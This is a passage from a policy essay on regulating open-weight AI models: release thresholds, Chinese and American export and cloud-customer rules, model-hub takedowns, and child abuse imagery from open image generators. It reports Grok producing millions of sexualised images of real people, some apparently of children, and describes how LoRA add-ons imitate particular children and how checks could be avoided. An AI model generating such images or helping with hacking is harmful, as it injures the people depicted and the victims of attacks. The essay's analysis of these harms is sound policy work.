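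DeepSeek may also apply its conditions differently over time. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins. Experts might accept in 2027 what they would have rejected in 2026, just because similar models have become common. OpenAI's secret thresholds for gpt-oss had the same weakness. DeepSeek does promise that each model card will summarise the test results and its reasons for publishing, so outsiders could at least notice if those reasons changed.

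Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek would face that conflict most sharply at L3, because developers most want to download a model that matches the best closed ones. A shared standard would reduce the pressure, since no company would lose users by being the only one to hold back. Other Chinese companies appear willing to accept some limits. According to Guancha, Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their most advanced models.

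### Chinese rules on open releases

China's government has more influence over these companies than any other government, but its existing rules mostly concern hosted services. Measures from 2023 require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The required tests deal largely with political and other forbidden content. The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering a service to the public in China, so uploading weights to a foreign website appears to be outside them.

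DeepSeek's ethics committee resembles those described in China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science and technology, which must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's committee is large enough, but according to published accounts, outsiders attend only by invitation. Permanent outside members with a vote would make its approval of L2 and L3 releases more credible.

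On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These controls come closer to regulating open weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

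The exemption for public technology is realistic, but it has the same weakness as L1, since each publication reduces what the government can control. The licence for new releases could matter more, because if it covers the first upload of a powerful model, Chinese officials could delay a release by Moonshot or DeepSeek. No American or European regulator can do that. How much this would reduce misuse depends on whether the officials examine the model's dangerous abilities or mainly protect China's technological lead. A simplified procedure might involve no safety tests.

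Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). Officials would at least know that a release was coming, but an export rule doesn't address misuse inside China. A general AI law could cover both exports and domestic misuse. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). If those standards included red lines for open weights, Moonshot and Z.ai would have to respect the same limits as DeepSeek, and none of the three could withdraw those limits by removing them from its website.

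## Rules for model hubs and cloud companies

After a developer publishes a model's weights, its policies no longer control what people do with them. But most people download the weights from a model hub such as Hugging Face, and they usually have to rent hardware from a cloud company to run a very large model. A regulator can place duties on both. Image generators give some idea of how well such duties would work, because people have misused open ones since 2022 and governments have had time to respond.

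### Child abuse imagery from open image generators

An image generator, which turns a written description into a picture, can combine things that appeared only separately in its training data. A model that has learned to depict both children and sex can therefore produce child sexual abuse material unless something prevents it. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, whose weights became public in 2022, ran on home computers, where filters on a company's servers could not block its output.

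The most detailed figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity with legal permission to examine such material. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the analysts counted both years the same way, still images fell by about a third and video accounted for all the growth. The analysts put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. Nearly all the AI images showed girls.

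These figures count only what the analysts saw, and the IWF believes that much more circulates on private devices and encrypted networks. Reports from the public are rising too. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. British children made 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, though some of those reports may involve ordinary photo editing.

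The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders, who can run them offline with no moderation. On some dark web forums, users warn each other against hosted services because a company might keep records and trace them, and some forums ban members who try to use these services. This is unusually direct evidence that openness increases one kind of misuse, because these offenders know about both kinds of model and choose the open ones to avoid being monitored.

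Most people who adapt a model don't need to retrain all of it. They can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all. LoRA trains two smaller grids, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together, the two grids hold 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as the full layer.

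This method needs only a few dozen photographs and an ordinary computer to make an add-on that imitates a particular child. In December 2025 the IWF's analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark web forum, including some that imitated child actors and known abuse victims. The add-ons are small files that are easy to share, but they don't work without the general model they modify. A government can therefore act against the add-ons, which often have no lawful purpose, or against the general models, which have many lawful uses.

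### Grok and the hosted alternative

A hosted image generator can also do harm on a large scale if its provider doesn't use its controls. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women to show them in underwear or wearing even less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. That figure isn't comparable with the IWF's 8,029, because many of the Grok images were probably legal and nobody examined them one by one.

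In January 2026 X limited image editing to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British, European and Californian authorities opened investigations. Reuters reporters could still get such pictures from Grok in early February. But with Grok, unlike with the copies of Stable Diffusion on people's own computers, xAI could change the service for every user at once, and regulators knew which company to investigate.

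Grok gave the ability to millions of people who would never have installed a model themselves, while open generators mainly served people willing to take some trouble to stay anonymous. The division isn't perfect, since the IWF said in January that it had found criminal images of girls on a dark web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok. Still, the episode is a good reason to judge hosted services by the safeguards they run rather than by their ability to run them.

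### What the new measures reach

Governments and companies have responded in several ways:

| Measure | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| American Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishing sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI fakes | Images that people keep to themselves, and the models |
| British offence of creating intimate images of adults (2026) | Making or requesting a fake, even if nobody shares it | People the police can't identify |
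| Planned British offence for abuse image generators | Models and add-ons made for child abuse imagery | General models that can also produce it |
| Removal by model hubs | Copies on large public websites | Downloaded copies and smaller websites |
| Pressure from payment companies | Businesses that need card payments | Free sharing and cryptocurrency |

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies whether the image was made with Grok, an open model or a camera, so it is hard to avoid by changing tools. But the victim has to find the image before requesting its removal, and by then other people may have saved it.

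Britain goes further by punishing the creation of an image. The offence covering images of adults took effect in February 2026, soon after the Grok episode. The Crime and Policing Bill would also make it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child abuse material. In March 2026, according to the IWF, the bill was a few weeks from becoming law. Unusually, this offence applies to the model itself, so police who find an add-on trained on a victim's photographs could bring charges without finding any images it produced. Possessing an ordinary image generator would stay legal, which is sensible because so many people use one.

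No American federal law specifically bans AI models made to generate child abuse imagery. According to the IWF, prosecutors can charge someone who produces images of a real child, or wholly artificial images that are legally obscene. But a federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material. The STOP CSAM Act, reintroduced in 2025, would extend the liability of companies that host or promote abuse material, with fines of up to $1 million per incident, or $5 million if a child comes to harm. The European Union is negotiating a directive that would criminalise creating, possessing or distributing models designed to generate such imagery.

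Criminal law probably works best against people who aren't trying hard to hide. In South Korea's 2024 crisis over sexual deepfakes, which spread through the military and more than 200 schools and universities, over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. The country then made it a crime to possess or view such images. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate may well stop if the law is clear and the police enforce it. This is probably less likely to deter members of a dark web forum, who already know they are breaking the law.

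In an IWF survey, 82% of British adults thought the government should ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. A developer could keep sexual images out of a new model's training data, so that the model never learns one of the two things it would need to combine to generate child sexual abuse images. Stability AI filtered out much of this sexual material for a later version of Stable Diffusion, but many users preferred the older version and kept using it. Testing a safeguard is legally risky, because a tester who gets round it may have created an illegal image. Britain is addressing this by letting designated bodies such as the IWF test models.

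### Removal from model hubs

In 2022 Hugging Face took down GPT-4chan, a text model trained on hateful posts from the forum 4chan. According to *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023), people had by then downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

Civitai, a hub for image models, was the larger test. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models that imitated identifiable people, most of them women. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies, but its card processor still cut it off that month. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

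The ban made the models harder to find, and casual users may not have followed them to another site. But anyone who had saved a copy before the ban could upload it again. Payment companies acted faster than a court would have, but they have no duty to hear an appeal. They may also cut off websites whose content is legal, and they have little influence over sellers who don't need them. One seller, in a dark web advertisement quoted by the IWF, accepted only Litecoin, a cryptocurrency.

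A law could make removal more consistent by requiring every large hub to:

- remove models made for child abuse imagery or for sexual imitations of real people, within a fixed time after a report;
- keep a record of who uploaded each model, and pass serious cases to the police;
- share the digital fingerprints of removed files with other hubs, so that they can block the same file.

Sharing fingerprints would have caught many of the models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, but it only works on exact copies, because changing a single weight gives a file a completely different fingerprint. Moderators would also need to look at the descriptions and sample pictures that uploaders use to attract downloads, since these often show a model's purpose faster than a test would.

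American hubs have limited legal reasons to do more than this, because Section 230 may protect them from civil suits over models their users upload.

A law could forbid model hubs to host the weights of a highly capable new model until its developer has published test results and a short waiting period has passed. The American and European governments have little direct power over a Beijing developer such as Moonshot, but they can regulate Hugging Face, which is based in New York and has staff in Europe, so the rule would apply to Moonshot's models as well as Meta's.

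Moonshot could still publish on its own website, on the Chinese hub ModelScope or through a file-sharing network, as the French company Mistral has done with some of its models, so anyone determined to get the weights would get them. But developers want companies to use their models, and companies prefer to download from a hub they already know, so Moonshot might accept a short delay to stay on Hugging Face. American courts might treat the rule as a restriction on publishing, which would raise the same uncertainty about free speech as a rule for developers. I think the rule would be worth trying for a 30-day wait, but not for a permanent ban, which would mostly send users to less careful hubs.

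### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

Downloading a large language model is much easier than running it. At normal speed, the chips have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If a user compresses each to four bits, or half a byte, they take up 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and 1,400 divided by 141 is 9.9, so the weights alone fill ten chips. Other open models need fewer:

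| Model | Weights | Memory at half a byte per weight | H200 chips for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 gigabytes | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 gigabytes | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | 10 |

K3 needs at least ten H200 chips, and more in practice, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and serving many users takes even more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. If an H200 costs about $30,000, ten cost $300,000 before the servers, so most users will rent.

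Renting chips is cheap by comparison. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, ten chips cost $480 a day and 64 cost about $3,070. A criminal gang could afford either, so the price isn't much of a safeguard. But someone has to open an account and pay, and the cloud company can keep a record of both.

### Licence terms as a safeguard

A developer can attach conditions to a model through its licence. Stable Diffusion's original licence forbade using the model to exploit or harm minors, and required anyone who passed on a modified version to keep the ban. The custom models on the dark web forum the IWF studied suggest that the ban achieved little. Harris points out that people who are already breaking the law don't care about licence terms. A licence is more useful to a hub, which can remove a modified model for breaching it without deciding whether the model is illegal.

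Licences can also influence companies that have a business to protect. Moonshot could require filters and customer checks in the separate agreements that some hosting companies need under Kimi K3's licence. But internal use needs no agreement. TechInformed reports that the licence defines internal use as use that gives nobody outside the organisation access to the model, its outputs or its abilities. A group that rents machines and runs K3 only for itself would therefore probably not need an agreement.

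The agreements also leave the choice of safeguards to Moonshot, which published K3 without effective refusals of hacking requests. An American or European government that wants hosts to filter requests would do better to require it of them directly, since it can regulate most hosts but not Moonshot.

### What cloud companies could do

Some companies run an open model themselves and sell access to it, much as OpenAI sells access to its own models. Others rent out bare machines, and the customer decides what to install. The same company often does both, but it can see much more in the first case:

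| Duty | When the company runs the model | When the company rents out machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | For those who want reduced safeguards | For those who rent many advanced chips |
| Keep records | Requests, for a limited time | Who rented what and when |
| Filter requests | Yes, if the model has dangerous abilities | No, because it would have to inspect the customer's work |
| Report incidents | Serious misuse that it detects | Serious misuse that others trace to its machines |

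Requiring cloud companies to identify every customer would affect millions of people who rent machines to run websites. A much narrower rule would require them to verify only customers who rent eight or more H200s at once. This would cover customers running K3 at normal speed, but not most students and small firms. A customer couldn't easily avoid the rule by renting five chips from each of two companies, because chips that share a model have to exchange data for every word it produces, which would be extremely slow over the ordinary internet.

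Incident reports from hosts could cover much of what the developers of open models can't report themselves. A host that closes an account for attempted hacking knows which model the customer was using. If large hosts had to report such cases to one agency, governments would have their first systematic figures on how people misuse open models.

The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was again calling on the American government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report suspicious behaviour. Microsoft has the staff to do this, but a smaller competitor might find it harder, so Microsoft could benefit from the rule as well as believe in it.

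The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies "legal clarity". That would help a company that suspects misuse and fears being sued for disclosing it, but the bill wouldn't require companies to look for misuse.

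### The American customer-check rule of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a proposed rule for cloud companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It covers companies that rent out computing power and storage. Foreign hackers had been using American machines to steal data and spy, then moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. Companies normally asked new customers for an email address and a payment method, neither of which reliably identifies a person.

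The proposal required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep the records securely. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their customers too. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict accounts from countries or people with a record of malicious use. Providers with a strong programme against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

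A provider would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer used its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This applied only to training, so a customer who rented ten chips to run a finished model wouldn't have triggered a report. The identity checks would have covered that customer only if they were foreign.

Most commenters on an earlier version expected substantial costs, and some argued that skilled attackers would get around any identity check. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. When the department published the full proposal, the i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about its effect on businesses and on the privacy of users worldwide. ITIF, a technology think tank, agreed with the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding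 the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took a position between these. They considered the identity checks an important step despite their limits, but advised the department not to monitor AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. Their position seems to fit the evidence best, because identity records help investigators when an attack comes from an American machine, but a customer who wants to hide a training run can choose a provider in another country.

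The Department of Commerce doesn't appear to have finished its proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. The AI part of the rule depended on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the whole rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

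### The November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips

American export controls had long stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but not from renting them. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use American chips in a Malaysian data centre without a licence.

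A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as an effort to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping the chips. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is Chinese.

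Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mainly because officials think buyers there might pass them on.

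The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

| Use | H200 chips | Share of the threshold |
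|---|---|---|
| Holding Kimi K3's weights | 10 | 1.3% |
| Running K3 as Moonshot recommends | 64 | 8% |
| The threshold | About 760 | 100% |

The rule therefore barely affects people who run K3, because they can rent far more computing power than they need without reaching the threshold. It also doesn't apply to customers from most countries. The rule is mainly about training, but it doesn't cover all training, since 760 chips running for 115 days would provide the 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Training a model the size of K3 would take far more chip-hours.

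Its main effect on open models may be to slow the Chinese companies that publish the strongest ones. That could give defenders more time before an open model catches up with the closed frontier, but it would delay safe and useful models just as much as dangerous ones.

The rule could still help with misuse indirectly, because it makes data centres identify their customers. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes its requirement of "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect ownership. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security similarly requires some foreign buyers of advanced chips to check their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A company that has set up these checks for export control could use them for safety at little extra cost. But the government would have to ask for different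 information, because a criminal gang may have no connection with China.

### How people could avoid the checks

**Smaller models.** A developer can use distillation to pass some of K3's abilities to a smaller model. One with 100 billion weights would take up 50 gigabytes at half a byte each, which fits on a single H200 or a well-equipped desktop computer. It would be less capable than K3, but perhaps capable enough for some attacks. If the number of weights needed for K3's abilities halved every year, a model as good as K3 would fit on five chips after one year and on a single chip after four. A threshold of eight chips would miss it within a year. Image generators are already small enough to fall below such a threshold, so customer checks by cloud companies would do little about abuse imagery.

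**Foreign hosts.** A customer who fails an American check can go to a provider in another country. The United States has some power over those providers too, as its export rules show, because many foreign data centres depend on American chips. It could allow chip sales only to providers that check their customers, though that wouldn't reach a Chinese provider using Chinese chips. Cooperation with allies would matter most for identity checks, since investigators often have to trace an attack through several countries.

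**Privately owned hardware.** Governments, universities and large companies own enough chips to run K3 without renting. Other people can buy used chips, or run the model from a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper but far slower. Slow answers would seriously hinder someone attacking a live network, but would matter less to someone searching old code for flaws over several weeks. Customer checks would therefore affect gangs and individuals more than foreign intelligence agencies, which are the most capable attackers.

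Checks also have drawbacks for innocent customers. A hospital may run an open model on rented machines so that no AI company sees its patients' records. If the cloud company had to inspect what the model was doing, the hospital would lose one of the main advantages of open weights. Some chips can now encrypt their memory so that even the cloud company can't read it, and a duty to inspect would discourage customers from using that protection. Stored copies of identity documents would also attract thieves.

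A rule could avoid most of this by limiting what companies collect from customers who rent bare machines. The customer's identity, the number of chips and the rental dates would be enough to help investigators find out who was behind an attack. If the police needed to know what the customer had run, they could ask a court for a warrant.
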